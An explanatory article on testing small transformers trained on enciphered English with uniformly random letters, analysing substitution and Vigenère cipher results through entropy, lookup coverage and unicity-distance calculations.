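# Testing language models trained on English text with uniformly random characters

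## What does a test on random characters change, and what does it leave alone?

A random-character test keeps a language model's task the same but replaces the text. Researchers first measure how well a model trained on English does a task on English text, such as decoding a cipher or copying a string. They then repeat the measurement on letters drawn independently, each of the 26 with probability 1/26. A model that does the task by a general rule should do about as well on the random letters, while one that relies on regularities of English, such as the high frequency of "e", should do worse. On some questions, though, those regularities legitimately help, so even a perfect predictor scores lower without them.

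### Prediction and in-context learning

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is the unit the model reads, usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, though in some small research models it is a single letter. During training, an algorithm runs the model on a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. This procedure doesn't separate regularities that belong to a task from those that merely hold in the training text, because learning either kind lowers the prediction error.

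A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but its behaviour can still adapt to its prompt, the text it gets as input. Given a short list of example inputs and outputs, a network can often infer the rule behind them and apply it to a new input, which is called in-context learning (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*). Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, studied a very simple form of it with small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Their prompt alternates enciphered letters with the originals and ends on an enciphered letter whose original the model must give. Each completed pair is one in-context example.

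Test data are out-of-distribution when they come from a different probability distribution than the training data. Random characters are out-of-distribution for a model trained on English, but the term also covers other situations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the mapping from inputs to answers. A model can fail on a new mapping even when the inputs look familiar. For example, when they trained transformers on linear functions and then supplied examples from another class of functions, the predictions still resembled those of a linear model fitted to the examples. A random-character test is meant to change the inputs but not the mapping.

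### Three ciphers

Ciphers suit this kind of test because their rules are exact and a program can generate as many problems as needed. A cipher uses a secret key to turn a message, called the plaintext, into a disguised form, called the ciphertext.

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, starting again at "a" after "z", so only 25 different shifts change the text. With a shift of 3, "hello" becomes "khoor".

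A Vigenère cipher applies several shifts in rotation. The letters of a keyword set the shifts, with "a" standing for 0, "b" for 1 and so on, so the key "cab" means shifts of 2, 0 and 1. That key turns "hello" into "jemno". The h moves two places, the e stays the same, the first l moves one place, the second l moves two, and the o stays the same.

A substitution cipher uses a permutation of the alphabet to replace each letter with a fixed partner. A permutation that sends h to q, e to m, l to x and o to a turns "hello" into "qmxxa". Double letters stay double, whereas the Vigenère key above turned the two l's into different letters. There are 26! permutations, about 4 × 10²⁶, so a model trained with a fresh random key in every prompt, like the one in the experiment by Korrapati and colleagues, will almost certainly never see the same key twice. It therefore can't rely on memorized keys, though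 the English it has memorized can still help.

### What English offers a predictor

English text has predictable patterns unrelated to ciphers. Some letters are much more common than others. About 12.7 per cent of letters are e and 9.1 per cent are t, while fewer than one in a thousand are z. Some letters also tend to follow others (h after t, u after q). The letters form words from a limited vocabulary, and the words have to make sense together.

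In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, added some of the statistical structure of English to random text one step at a time. Choosing letters and spaces with equal probability produced strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Choosing each character independently, but at its frequency in English, produced "OCRO HLI RGWR", and making each character depend on the two before it produced "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT". A test on uniformly random characters uses text like the first example, which has neither English letter frequencies nor any dependence between characters.

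The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of a letter and the sum runs over the alphabet. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Entropy is highest when all letters are equally likely, and for 26 equally likely letters it is log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits. With the frequencies of English it is about 4.18 bits. The gap is only half a bit, which is perhaps less than one would expect from so lopsided a distribution.

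Most of the predictability of English comes from word order, vocabulary and meaning. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used an older frequency table to estimate the entropy of single letters at 4.14 bits. The estimate fell to 3.56 bits per letter when the predictor knew the preceding letter, about 3.3 when it knew the preceding two, and roughly one when he included statistical effects spanning up to 100 letters. In one demonstration, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, including spaces, and got 89 of 129 right on the first try. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar entropy estimate by using a language model to assign probabilities to the tokens of 925 stories. The average was 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token, which is roughly one bit per character at three to four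 characters per token. For uniformly random letters, the entropy stays at 4.70 bits per letter however much of the string the predictor has seen, because earlier letters carry no information about later ones.

How often letters repeat also matters for ciphers. Two letters picked at random from English text match with probability about 0.066 (the sum of the squared letter frequencies), compared with 1/26, or about 0.038, for uniform letters. Repeats are therefore more common early in an English prompt, and they help a decoder because it doesn't have to guess a letter that has already appeared with its counterpart in the cipher. A substitution cipher only renames letters, so it doesn't change the matching probability. The uneven letter frequencies of English remain visible in the ciphertext, which is how codebreakers could attack such ciphers by counting letters, without worked examples. Counting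 doesn't help with enciphered random letters, because each letter is equally likely.

### What stays the same

A test on random characters can change how the letters are distributed and little else, as in the experiment by Korrapati and colleagues. They took their training messages from a large collection of web text, put everything in lower case and removed spaces, digits and punctuation, so that the model read 26 tokens, one for each letter. For the random test they drew the plaintext letters uniformly. The cipher, the alphabet and the alternation of ciphertext and plaintext stayed the same, and the model had already processed every symbol many times. Their substitution model still decoded well, though it needed more examples to reach the same accuracy.

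When a model reads one letter per token, unfamiliar symbols cannot explain a lower score on random characters. Large general-purpose models mostly read chunks of several letters, so switching to random strings also changes how the letters are grouped into tokens. That change can confound results such as those in *SyntaxBench* (2026), where random strings were easier than English words in some comparisons.

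### Settled and unsettled answers

Switching from English text to random characters can change some correct answers even when the task stays the same, but it leaves others unchanged. Suppose a prompt for a substitution cipher has shown the five pairs that encode "hello" as "qmxxa", and the next ciphertext letter is x. The examples have already paired x with l, so the answer is l whether the message is English or random, and knowing English can't improve on it. This answer is settled because the examples and the rule of the cipher leave only one possibility.

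Suppose the next ciphertext letter is t, which has not appeared before. It could stand for any of the 22 plaintext letters other than h, e, l and o. Going by English letter frequencies alone, the best guess is "t", with a probability of about 13 per cent (9.1 divided by the 69.7 per cent of English text that the 22 letters make up). A predictor that also used letter order and vocabulary could often do better. In random text, each of the 22 letters has a probability of 1/22, about 4.5 per cent, so no guess is better than another. The best prediction changes even though the prompt is the same, because it depended on the plaintext being English.

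For someone who has the key, random plaintext changes only the inputs. The model isn't given the key, so it has to estimate the probability of each answer given the prompt. Wherever the examples leave the answer open, that probability depends on where the plaintext came from, so the inputs and the mapping are not cleanly separate for the model.

The number of undetermined answers depends on the cipher and the number of examples. One pair of plaintext and ciphertext letters determines the key of a shift cipher. If a decoder knows that a Vigenère key has three letters, three consecutive pairs determine every later answer, even for ciphertext letters that haven't appeared before. In "jemno", for example, the n is new, but it is the fourth letter, where the shift of 2 applies again, so it must decode to l. In a substitution cipher, each pair reveals the mapping for only one letter, so rare letters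 can remain undetermined for a long time. When the task is to copy a string that appears in full in the prompt, every answer is determined from the start.

A lower score on answers that the prompt's examples settle is a real failure, because the model had the information it needed. Some drop is unavoidable on unsettled answers, since expectations learned from English no longer help with them. A model that still guesses "t" for an unseen letter does no worse than it would with any other available guess, provided the examples haven't ruled out "t", because the text is uniformly random. Its English expectations do harm only if they override what the examples have settled.

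### A general rule or a shortcut

Researchers use a test on random characters to learn whether a model that succeeds on English has acquired a general rule, such as "find the earlier occurrence of this ciphertext letter and give the partner it had there", or a shortcut tied to the training text. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input and has a shorter description. In their simplest example, the intended rule accepts strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If training covers only strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that merely lists those two gets every training case right but wrongly rejects 000111.

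A model decoding a message might take a shortcut by completing English words instead of using the cipher. Suppose the plaintext so far reads "hell", and an earlier pair matched the next ciphertext letter with o. Looking up the pair and completing the word both give o. The two procedures agree at many positions in English messages, so a high score on those messages doesn't show which one the model used. Random text has no words to complete, so only the lookup still works.

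However, the test exposes only shortcuts that rely on English. It misses others, such as reliance on a fixed key length or the usual length of a prompt, because replacing the text with random characters doesn't change these features. Not every use of English is a shortcut in this sense, since an ideal predictor of English would also guess "t" for an unseen letter.

A model may also use both a general rule and remembered regularities. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on mixtures of simple tasks, such as estimating the contents of an urn from a sequence of draws. They could predict the transformers' outputs almost perfectly with a weighted average of two predictors, one that assumes the current task appeared in training and one that allows for any task from the wider distribution from which the training tasks were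 drawn. The weights depended on the number of different training tasks and the length of training. These were toy problems with no English text, but the result is evidence against assuming that a network must use only one of the two approaches.

Larger models show a similar mixture on ciphers. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode shift ciphers step by step. Accuracy was far higher when the plaintext was a common word than when it was a nonsense string, which suggests that the model used expectations about English. Accuracy also tended to fall as the shift required more steps along the alphabet, a pattern that remembered words alone would not produce.

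## Does a transformer trained on English decode a substitution cipher over random letters?

Korrapati and colleagues found that a transformer trained only on enciphered English could also decode enciphered random letters, about as accurately as two simple decoding programs written for the cipher. They concluded that the model had learned a general algorithm for substitution ciphers, not just the statistics of English. The strength of this evidence depends on how well any decoder could have done on random letters, which is quick to calculate.

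### Training on enciphered English

A prompt in the experiment has the form

c₁, m₁, c₂, m₂, …, cₙ, mₙ, cₙ₊₁

where each c is a ciphertext letter and each m is the plaintext letter it stands for. The model has to supply mₙ₊₁. Under the key that turns "hello" into "qmxxa", the first five pairs read "q h m e x l x l a o", and the sixth ciphertext letter comes next.

Ciphertext and plaintext use the same 26 tokens, so only a letter's position in the sequence distinguishes them. This makes the task a little harder than it looks, because a correct lookup has to search only the ciphertext positions. Suppose the sixth ciphertext letter is h. The prompt already contains an h followed by an m, but that h was plaintext and the m belongs to the next pair. A model that repeated whatever followed the last h would answer m, which is unrelated to h's partner in the key.

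Korrapati and colleagues trained the model on messages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, each enciphered with a new key. The model had to predict every plaintext letter from everything before it in the prompt, including the first letter, for which it had no examples. A transformer computes the predictions for all positions in one pass, so a single prompt supplies many training problems. The training objective did not include predicting the ciphertext letters.

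The network is small and follows the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, 8 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier positions) and 9.5 million weights, and it represents each token with 256 numbers. Korrapati and colleagues trained it from scratch, so the only English in its training was in those messages. Training ran on a single graphics card for 20,000 steps, with 64 prompts in each.

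This training strongly rewards looking up earlier pairs in the prompt. Each ciphertext letter can be new only once, so at most 26 predictions in any prompt involve a letter that hasn't appeared yet, and the model can look up all the other answers. Korrapati and colleagues tried prompt lengths from 128 to 2,048 tokens, or 64 to 1,024 pairs, and saw similar training curves. The model can look up at least 38 of the 64 answers at the shortest length and more than 97 per cent at the longest. Knowledge of English can lower the loss on the remaining answers, but a model that didn't learn to look up pairs would do badly on most of its training problems.

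### Accuracy on English and on random letters

Korrapati and colleagues compared the model with two baselines. The lookup decoder stores the pairs given in the prompt and uses them to decode. If a ciphertext letter is new, it returns a space, which is always wrong. The frequency decoder works the same way, except that for a new ciphertext letter it returns the most common English letter that has not yet appeared in the plaintext.

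The frequency decoder only loosely resembles the codebreakers' letter counting, though they describe it as a version of that method. In these prompts, any ciphertext letter that has occurred before appeared with its plaintext letter, so any letter still in doubt has a count of zero, and counting can't help decode it. The decoder uses English only to rank the plaintext letters that are left.

On English messages, the model's accuracy rose with the number of examples about as fast as the two baselines' did, and seemed slightly higher than both. Korrapati and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned how common each English letter is. That would explain why it beat the lookup decoder, but the frequency decoder also uses letter frequencies, so the model presumably used some knowledge of letter order or vocabulary as well. It can't have used much, because a good predictor can guess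 much of English text from context and would have beaten the frequency decoder by a larger margin.

They also report high accuracy on English when the ciphertext letter had not appeared in the prompt, and suggest that the model builds an internal representation of the key and applies it to such letters. It is plausible that the model builds this representation. But the claim that it applies the key to new letters can't be right as it stands, because the pairs don't determine what a new letter stands for. Success on those letters has to come mostly from knowing English.

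For the random test, Korrapati and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of examples and describe the outcome in words, but give no accuracy values. The model needed more examples than on English to reach a given accuracy, which they say they expected. It stayed very close to the two baselines, and from this they infer that it had "internalized a general algorithm" for the cipher.

### How often lookup can succeed

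The lookup decoder is right exactly when the next ciphertext letter has already appeared, so its expected accuracy equals the coverage, the probability that this has happened. Suppose that letters occur independently and that letter i has probability pᵢ. The probability that letter i comes next and was absent from all n examples is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over the alphabet gives the probability that the next letter is new, and the coverage is what remains:

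coverage after n examples = 1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Statisticians call the subtracted sum the expected missing mass. Lee and Böhme (2024) introduce it in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* with an urn of coloured balls, where it is the expected share of balls whose colour has not come up in the first n draws. The formula gives the same result for the plaintext and the ciphertext.

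For uniformly random letters, every pᵢ is 1/26 and the formula reduces to 1 − (25/26)ⁿ. In English, the common letters appear early and also make up most of the text that follows. The letter e has a probability of 12.7 per cent, so the chance that it hasn't appeared after ten letters is about 26 per cent. For z that chance is over 99 per cent, but z is rarely the next letter. With a standard table of English letter frequencies, the formula gives the accuracies below. The last column is for random text and includes the best possible guess for each new letter.

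| Examples in the prompt | Lookup on English | Lookup on random letters | Best possible on random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.5% | 32.4% | 36.3% |
| 26 | 75.7% | 63.9% | 67.8% |
| 50 | 89.5% | 85.9% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 96.6% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

After ten examples, a flawless lookup decoder scores 14 percentage points lower on random letters than on English, even though it uses no knowledge of English. It does worse because random letters repeat less often, so more of the questions are about letters that weren't in the examples.

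The same decoder also needs more examples on random letters than on English. It needs 18 rather than 12 to reach 50 per cent accuracy, 36 rather than 26 to reach 75 per cent, and 59 rather than 52 to reach 90 per cent. Korrapati and colleagues observed the same pattern in their model, but this doesn't show that the model relied on English, because a perfect lookup would also have needed the extra examples.

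Lookup is more accurate on English than on random letters until a little above 70 examples, where both accuracies are near 94 per cent. After that it does better on random letters, reaching 95 per cent after 77 examples, compared with 81 on English, because some English letters are very rare. After 100 examples, an English prompt still lacks five or six letters of the alphabet on average, compared with about half a letter for a random prompt. This reversal is a sharper check on a model than the need for more examples. If a model with 100 examples still decodes random letters less accurately than a lookup decoder decodes English, it is not using all the information in the examples.

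The figures for random letters are exact because a program draws those letters independently. The English figures are approximate because letters in real text depend on their neighbours, and a passage about zebras, for example, will repeat the letter z. The lookup baseline avoids this problem when it runs on the same prompts as the model, since its score directly measures the coverage of those prompts.

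### What elimination adds

A decoder can do slightly better than lookup on random letters, because the key is one-to-one and a new ciphertext letter can't stand for a plaintext letter already used. Lin (2024) proves in *Revisiting Unicity Distance* that the known pairs of plaintext and ciphertext letters give no other information about the rest of the key. When a message contains d different letters, (26 − d)! permutations are consistent with the plaintext and ciphertext, all equally likely.

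Guessing by elimination adds little accuracy. If d different letters have appeared, the next letter is new with probability (26 − d)/26, and a guess among the 26 − d unused letters is then right with probability 1/(26 − d). The product is 1/26, or 3.8 percentage points, for any d below 26. Once all 26 letters have appeared, the gain is zero, so the average gain never exceeds 1/26. After 100 random letters, about 58 per cent of prompts contain the whole alphabet, and the average gain is down to 1.6 points.

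Guessing is more accurate on English than on random letters, because some unused letters are more likely than others to come next. Before any examples, a decoder that always answers "e" is right 12.7 per cent of the time. After ten examples, guessing the most common unused letter adds about nine percentage points to lookup, for an expected accuracy of roughly 56 per cent, compared with 36 per cent on random letters. A decoder that makes no mistakes with the cipher and uses only the letter frequencies of English therefore drops 20 points when the plaintext becomes random.

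This procedure is the frequency decoder that Korrapati and colleagues used as a baseline. Since its preference for common English letters does no harm on random text, it is an ideal decoder for their random test. The lookup decoder is never more than 3.8 points behind it on average. If the model was very close to both curves, it was also close to the best possible score, so their result is stronger than a comparison with two "simple baselines" would suggest.

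On English, the same two baselines fall far short of the best possible performance. Neither uses letter order, words or meaning, all of which would help with new letters early in the prompt, so the model could slightly outperform both there.

### Ciphertext without the pairs

When the plaintext is English, the ciphertext itself provides information about the key, because few of the possible decipherments make sense. This is why people can solve substitution ciphers in newspaper puzzles without worked examples. The calculation so far has included only the information from the example pairs.

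Shannon worked out how much ciphertext this takes in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He called it the unicity distance, the approximate length at which only one sensible solution remains. It depends on the entropy of the key and the redundancy of the language, which is the difference between the highest possible entropy per letter and the actual entropy per letter. The key of a substitution cipher has an entropy of log₂ 26! = 88.4 bits. For English, the highest possible entropy is 4.7 bits per letter and a conventional estimate of the actual entropy is 1.5, which leaves a redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter.

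One way to derive the formula is to count the wrong keys that still produce sensible text. There are 2^H(K) keys, where H(K) is the entropy of the key in bits. Only a fraction of about 2^(−ND) of all strings of N letters are plausible English, where D is the redundancy per letter. If decoding with a wrong key amounts to picking a string at random, the expected number of wrong keys that give plausible English is about

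2^(H(K) − ND)

With 20 letters of ciphertext, around 22 million keys are still expected to produce plausible English. That number falls to one at the unicity distance, N = H(K)/D, which is 88.4/3.2, or roughly 28 letters. The distance depends on the estimated entropy of English, and would be about 24 letters if that entropy were only one bit per letter.

Shannon assumed less redundancy, about 2.3 bits per letter, but he accounted for short messages not using the whole key. He estimated a unicity distance of about 27 letters from his curves, and between 20 and 30 from the practical experience he could find. A message of 30 letters nearly always had a single solution, and it was usually easy to find several for a message of 20.

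His worked example uses a shift cipher, which has so few keys that one can list every decipherment. The message began with "creas", from the middle of the word "increases". After four letters, only two of the 26 shifts still had a non-negligible probability. The wrong one, which gave "pern", had 63 per cent and the correct one had 37. The fifth letter turned "pern" into "pernf", which left only the correct shift. Each additional letter eliminates keys because most strings are not English.

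This mechanism does not work on random letters. Every string is equally likely, so "pernf" is as plausible a message as "creas", and no amount of ciphertext favours one shift over another. The same holds for a substitution cipher. The redundancy D is zero, so H(K)/D is infinite. Shannon proved that when letters are independent and equally likely, intercepting ciphertext never reduces an attacker's uncertainty about the key. The ciphertext still shows which positions hold the same letter, but every key fits that pattern equally well.

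This conclusion holds only if the plaintext could be any string. Lin measured how many letters of ciphertext an attacker needs to identify a passage known to come from one of six English novels. At 18 letters there were 2,772,123 distinct passages, and 99.2 per cent of them had a unique pattern of repeated letters. The classical estimate of 28 letters was too high partly because it counts keys, and many keys that differ only in unused letters yield the same plaintext. Lin then repeated the calculation with lists of uniformly random strings. Identification passed 99 per cent at 21 letters, only three more than for the novels. Having a short list of candidates helped the attacker in both cases, and the candidates did not have to be English.

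Korrapati and colleagues drew their random plaintext from all possible strings, so their model had no such list to use. All its information about the key came from the example pairs. The first pair supplies log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits, the next one with a new letter supplies log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits, and so on. Once 25 different letters have appeared, the total is the full 88.4 bits, since the last letter follows by elimination. With uniformly random letters, this takes about 74 pairs on average.

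### How far the result supports a general rule

A model that ignored the pairs would get 1/26 of the random letters right, or 3.8 per cent, however good it was at English. High accuracy on random letters is therefore strong evidence that the model uses the pairs. High accuracy on English is weaker evidence, because a model could also get letters right by completing words or, with a long enough prompt, could in principle recover the key from the ciphertext alone.

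The test can also reveal two faults that English text would mostly hide. The letters j, q, x and z make up about half a per cent of English letters but 15 per cent of random ones. A model could be poor at producing them because it rarely had to during training. This would barely affect its English score, but it could lower its score on random letters by up to 15 points, and a 15-point drop would put it well below the lookup curve. Likewise, a model that followed English letter patterns instead of the pairs, for instance by answering e after "th" when the pairs give k, would make mistakes throughout a random message. The closeness of the curves is evidence against both faults.

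It is hard to say how strongly it counts against them without numbers, because overall accuracy combines answers on letters the examples have shown with answers on new letters. Suppose the model matched the lookup decoder's accuracy of 32.4 per cent on random letters after ten examples. It might have looked up every shown letter correctly and gained nothing from the new ones, or it might have guessed the new letters as well as possible and got 12 per cent of the shown letters wrong. The same ambiguity could hide an error rate on shown letters of 6 per cent after 26 examples, and of less than 2 per cent after 100. Korrapati and colleagues did not score shown and new letters separately, so the right-hand end of the curve is the most informative part.

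The result for this cipher comes from a single trained model and has no error bars, so it doesn't show how much the outcome varies between training runs. Another model with the same design and data might have learned a different mixture of lookup and English. I expect the basic finding to hold in repeated runs, though, because nearly all the training signal favours lookup.

Subtracting the random score from the English score would not measure the model's reliance on English either. After ten examples, the ideal decoder that knows only letter frequencies scores about 20 points lower on random letters than on English. About 14 of those points are lost because random letters repeat less often. The other five or six are lost because letter frequencies no longer help with new letters, and only these depend on knowledge of English.

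Accuracy also can't show whether the model was still predicting English during the random test, since guessing common unused letters doesn't lower its accuracy there. Only the probabilities it assigns can show this. Before any examples, a predictor that assigns each letter its English frequency has an average loss of 5.6 bits on uniformly random letters, while one that assigns all letters equal probability has a loss of 4.7 bits. The extra 0.9 bits come mostly from letters such as q and z, which the first predictor gives very low probabilities. Korrapati and colleagues compared accuracies, so their result is compatible with a model that kept predicting English but couldn't gain accuracy by doing so.

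That would not contradict their conclusion if the "general algorithm" is lookup. A model can use the pairs wherever they determine the answer and rely on its knowledge of English elsewhere. In the random test, knowing English doesn't help, so nearly all of the score comes from lookup.

Korrapati and colleagues also argue that there are too many keys for the model to have memorized them. But a model that completed English words would decode text with unfamiliar keys too, at least some of the time, and only the random letters rule out that explanation.

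However, lookup is a simple algorithm. A few lines of code can store each pair and retrieve it when the ciphertext letter recurs. A model can do this without having learned anything about codebreaking. Deciphering English without example pairs is a different skill, and this test cannot measure it because random plaintext can't be recovered without such pairs.

Two ciphertext letters never share a plaintext letter, and this is the one small part of the cipher's logic that goes beyond lookup. A model that had learned this would avoid used letters when it guessed, and it could work out the last letter of the alphabet after seeing the other 25. On random text, the benefit is at most 3.8 points, the gap between the two baselines. Describing the model as "very close" to both doesn't show whether it was nearer to the upper or the lower one, so the experiment leaves open whether it had learned that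 the key is one-to-one.

Korrapati and colleagues demonstrated generality only across plaintexts and keys, with the rest of the task unchanged. Their Vigenère model, which had to track positions in a repeating key, lost its early advantage over the baselines when the letters became random, so a good result on one cipher doesn't guarantee the same on another. For the substitution cipher, the simplest explanation is that the model looks up the pairs it has been shown, on random letters as on English. The published comparison doesn't precisely establish its error rate.

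## Why does a model trained on the Vigenère cipher lose its early advantage on random letters?

The Vigenère model loses its early advantage because that advantage came from predicting English. Until the prompt has shown the whole key, the next ciphertext letter carries no information about the plaintext, so on random letters the model can only guess. After that, the model decodes random letters perfectly, though it can still fail if the key length differs from the one in training.

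### Accuracy before and after 32 examples

Korrapati and colleagues trained this model on English messages, as they had the substitution model, but enciphered each message with its own random Vigenère key, always 32 letters long.

Each pair in the prompt reveals one shift of the 32-letter key. The first 32 answers each use a shift that the prompt has not yet shown, even after 31 pairs. The key then repeats, so the earlier pairs determine every later answer. With a substitution cipher, the information builds up gradually, and a lookup decoder already gets 70 per cent of random letters right after 31 examples.

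Both baselines for this experiment are given the key length, which is 32 letters. The naive decoder records the shift at each key position and returns a space where it has no shift yet. The frequency decoder returns "e" instead. Their expected scores follow from the cipher, as does the best possible score on random letters if the key letters are random too.

| | English, under 32 examples | Random letters, under 32 examples | Either text, 32 or more |
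|---|---|---|---|
| Naive decoder | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Frequency decoder | about 12.7% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Best possible | depends on how well one can predict English | 3.8% | 100% |

On English, the model beat both baselines before the 32nd example. On random letters, its early accuracy dropped to roughly that of the frequency decoder. It reached 100 per cent accuracy at the 32nd example on both.

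### Can a model infer a key letter it has not seen?

Korrapati and colleagues suggest that the model's early success on English comes partly from inferring key positions that the prompt has not yet revealed, which they describe as "a form of algorithmic pattern completion". This inference can't explain that success if the letters of the key are independent and uniformly random.

Let m be the next plaintext letter, k the new key letter and c the ciphertext letter, all numbered from 0 to 25, so that c = m + k, starting again at 0 after 25. "Past" stands for all the earlier pairs. Bayes' rule gives

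P(m | c, past) = P(m | past) × P(c | m, past) / P(c | past)

For any given m, exactly one key letter produces c, and that key letter has probability 1/26 whatever the earlier pairs were. So P(c | m, past) is 1/26 for every m. Averaging over m, P(c | past) is 1/26 as well. The two cancel, which leaves

P(m | c, past) = P(m | past)

A decoder that has seen the ciphertext letter is no better informed about the plaintext letter than one that hasn't.

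Suppose the plaintext so far is "hell" and the next ciphertext letter is x. From the plaintext alone, a predictor might give o a probability of 60 per cent and i, as in "hell is", 15 per cent. To produce x, o needs a shift of 9 and i needs a shift of 15, and these shifts are equally likely. The probability of an o enciphered as x is therefore 0.60/26, or 2.3 per cent, and that of an i enciphered as x is 0.15/26, or 0.6 per cent. The total over all 26 plaintext letters is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent. Dividing by this total gives back the original 60 and 15 per cent, as it would for any other ciphertext letter.

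A one-time pad is a cipher whose random key is as long as the message and used only once. Shannon proved in his 1949 paper on secrecy systems that intercepting a message encrypted this way gives an attacker no information about its content. The first 32 letters of each message in this experiment are effectively encrypted with a one-time pad. The earlier pairs don't help, because they reveal only earlier key letters, which are independent of the new one.

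A model could still represent a guess about the new key letter. If it expects the plaintext letter o and sees x, it can subtract to get a shift of 9. But this guess about the key comes entirely from the guess about the plaintext, so it can't make the plaintext guess more accurate.

The argument depends on how the keys were chosen. Korrapati and colleagues describe them only as "randomly chosen keywords" and give the number of possible keys as 26 to the power of the key length. That suggests independent, uniform letters, as does the fact that hardly any English words have 32 letters, but they don't say so. If some key letters were more common than others, the ciphertext would reveal something about the plaintext. If key letters followed English frequencies, a decoder could assume that each unknown key letter was e, subtract a shift of 4, and get 12.7 per cent of random plaintext letters right.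 The model's early accuracy on random letters was close to the 3.8 per cent it would get by always answering "e", so there is no sign that it had uneven keys to exploit.

### Predicting English from the letters already revealed

In the first 32 positions, the model has the plaintext of every earlier letter. It can use these letters to predict the next one, much as the person in Shannon's guessing experiment did. The ciphertext letter before each of these early answers gives an ideal predictor no useful information.

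From the random-letter test, Korrapati and colleagues conclude that the model's advantage on English comes largely from its implicit knowledge of letter frequencies. The advantage does come from knowledge of English, but letter frequencies alone can't explain it. The frequency decoder always answers "e", and no method that uses only the frequencies of single letters can do better on average. The model beat this decoder, so it must have used the order of letters or the vocabulary of English, for instance by predicting h after t.

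Knowledge of English made much less difference with the substitution cipher, because the model could look up a growing share of the answers from the start. In the first 32 positions of a Vigenère message, the model can use only its knowledge of English.

With random plaintext, P(m | past) is 1/26 for every letter, so this source of accuracy disappears. On average, between one and two of the model's first 32 answers will be correct, whichever letters it outputs.

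The early part of the random-letter curve therefore doesn't show what strategy the model uses. Korrapati and colleagues conclude that without English to rely on, the model "behaves similarly to a frequency-based decoder". Its accuracy matches that decoder's, but any model that answered with letters would match it too. The drop from English to random text is some evidence against their suggestion that the model infers unseen key letters. The key is just as random in both tests, so that ability should work equally well on both.

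### What perfect accuracy requires

The curve is more revealing from 32 examples onwards. Suppose the first pair was q and h, a shift of nine, and the 33rd ciphertext letter is c. Moving back nine places from c gives t. The model has to find the right earlier pair, work out its shift and apply that shift to a different letter.

A substitution cipher can be solved by finding an earlier c in the prompt and repeating the plaintext letter paired with it. Here, that lookup would be right only about as often as chance, because c might not have appeared before, and if it had, it would usually have had a different shift and so a different plaintext letter.

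The Vigenère model gets all the random letters right, which also rules out two faults that were hard to exclude for the substitution model. If it were poor at producing rare letters, or if a bias towards likely English text overrode the shift, it would score noticeably below 100 per cent. The result is good evidence that the model decodes by arithmetic on the letters, and that this arithmetic doesn't depend on the text being English.

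### Keys of 16 and 20 letters

Korrapati and colleagues trained the model only on 32-letter keys, but also tested it with keys of 16 and 20 letters. With 16-letter keys, it reached high accuracy only after 32 examples, while a decoder built for that length needs 16. With 20-letter keys, its accuracy stayed near chance however many examples it had.

Both results would follow if the model always copies the shift from 32 letters back. This is an inference from the accuracies. In the prompt, where each letter of the message takes up two tokens, the pair it needs would begin 64 tokens earlier. The rule would be

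predicted mⱼ = cⱼ − (cⱼ₋₃₂ − mⱼ₋₃₂)

with the same wrap-around as before. The prediction differs from the true letter by the difference between two key letters, the one used at position j and the one used 32 positions earlier. If these are the same key letter, the answer is right.

A 16-letter key repeats exactly twice in 32 letters, so the rule finds the correct shift from the 33rd letter onwards. Before then there is no letter 32 places back, so the rule can't use the repetitions that begin at the 17th letter. With a 20-letter key, message letters 32 places apart use different key letters. For example, the first letter of the message uses the first letter of the key, but the 33rd uses the 13th. Two independent key letters match one time in 26, so the accuracy is 3.8 per cent whether the message is English or random.

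Korrapati and colleagues interpret the first result as generalization to shorter keys, given enough context. But a 16-letter key written twice is a 32-letter key, so the model can handle it without having learned anything about other lengths, even though a random generator would almost never produce such a key. In this test, the model may have generalized to new keys, as it does all the time, rather than to a new period.

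If this explanation is right, keys of 4 or 8 letters should also become readable after exactly 32 examples, while accuracy on keys of 24 or 31 letters should stay at chance from then on. If the messages are English, a model tested on 20-letter keys should do better than chance over the first 32 letters, while it is still predicting text, and then get worse when it starts copying the wrong shifts. The written description of the experiment, near-chance accuracy with no improvement, fits the letters after the first 32 better than the earlier ones, but it doesn't specify whether the messages were English. The results would also be the same whether the model looks 32 letters back or has learned each position's place in a 32-letter cycle.

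Experiments on simpler tasks make it plausible that a transformer would learn to look back a fixed distance. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences in which a "trigger" token appeared twice. The model had to repeat the token that had followed the first trigger. In training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equalled the number between the two triggers, so the position of the second trigger was enough to locate the answer. When that number was always three, the model learned a strong link from position 9 to position 5, where the answer always was. When it varied from three to eight, the links between positions were weaker, and the model relied mainly on matching the trigger itself. Training put even less pressure on Korrapati and colleagues' model to learn anything other than a fixed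 distance, because looking 32 letters back was the correct method for every training message.

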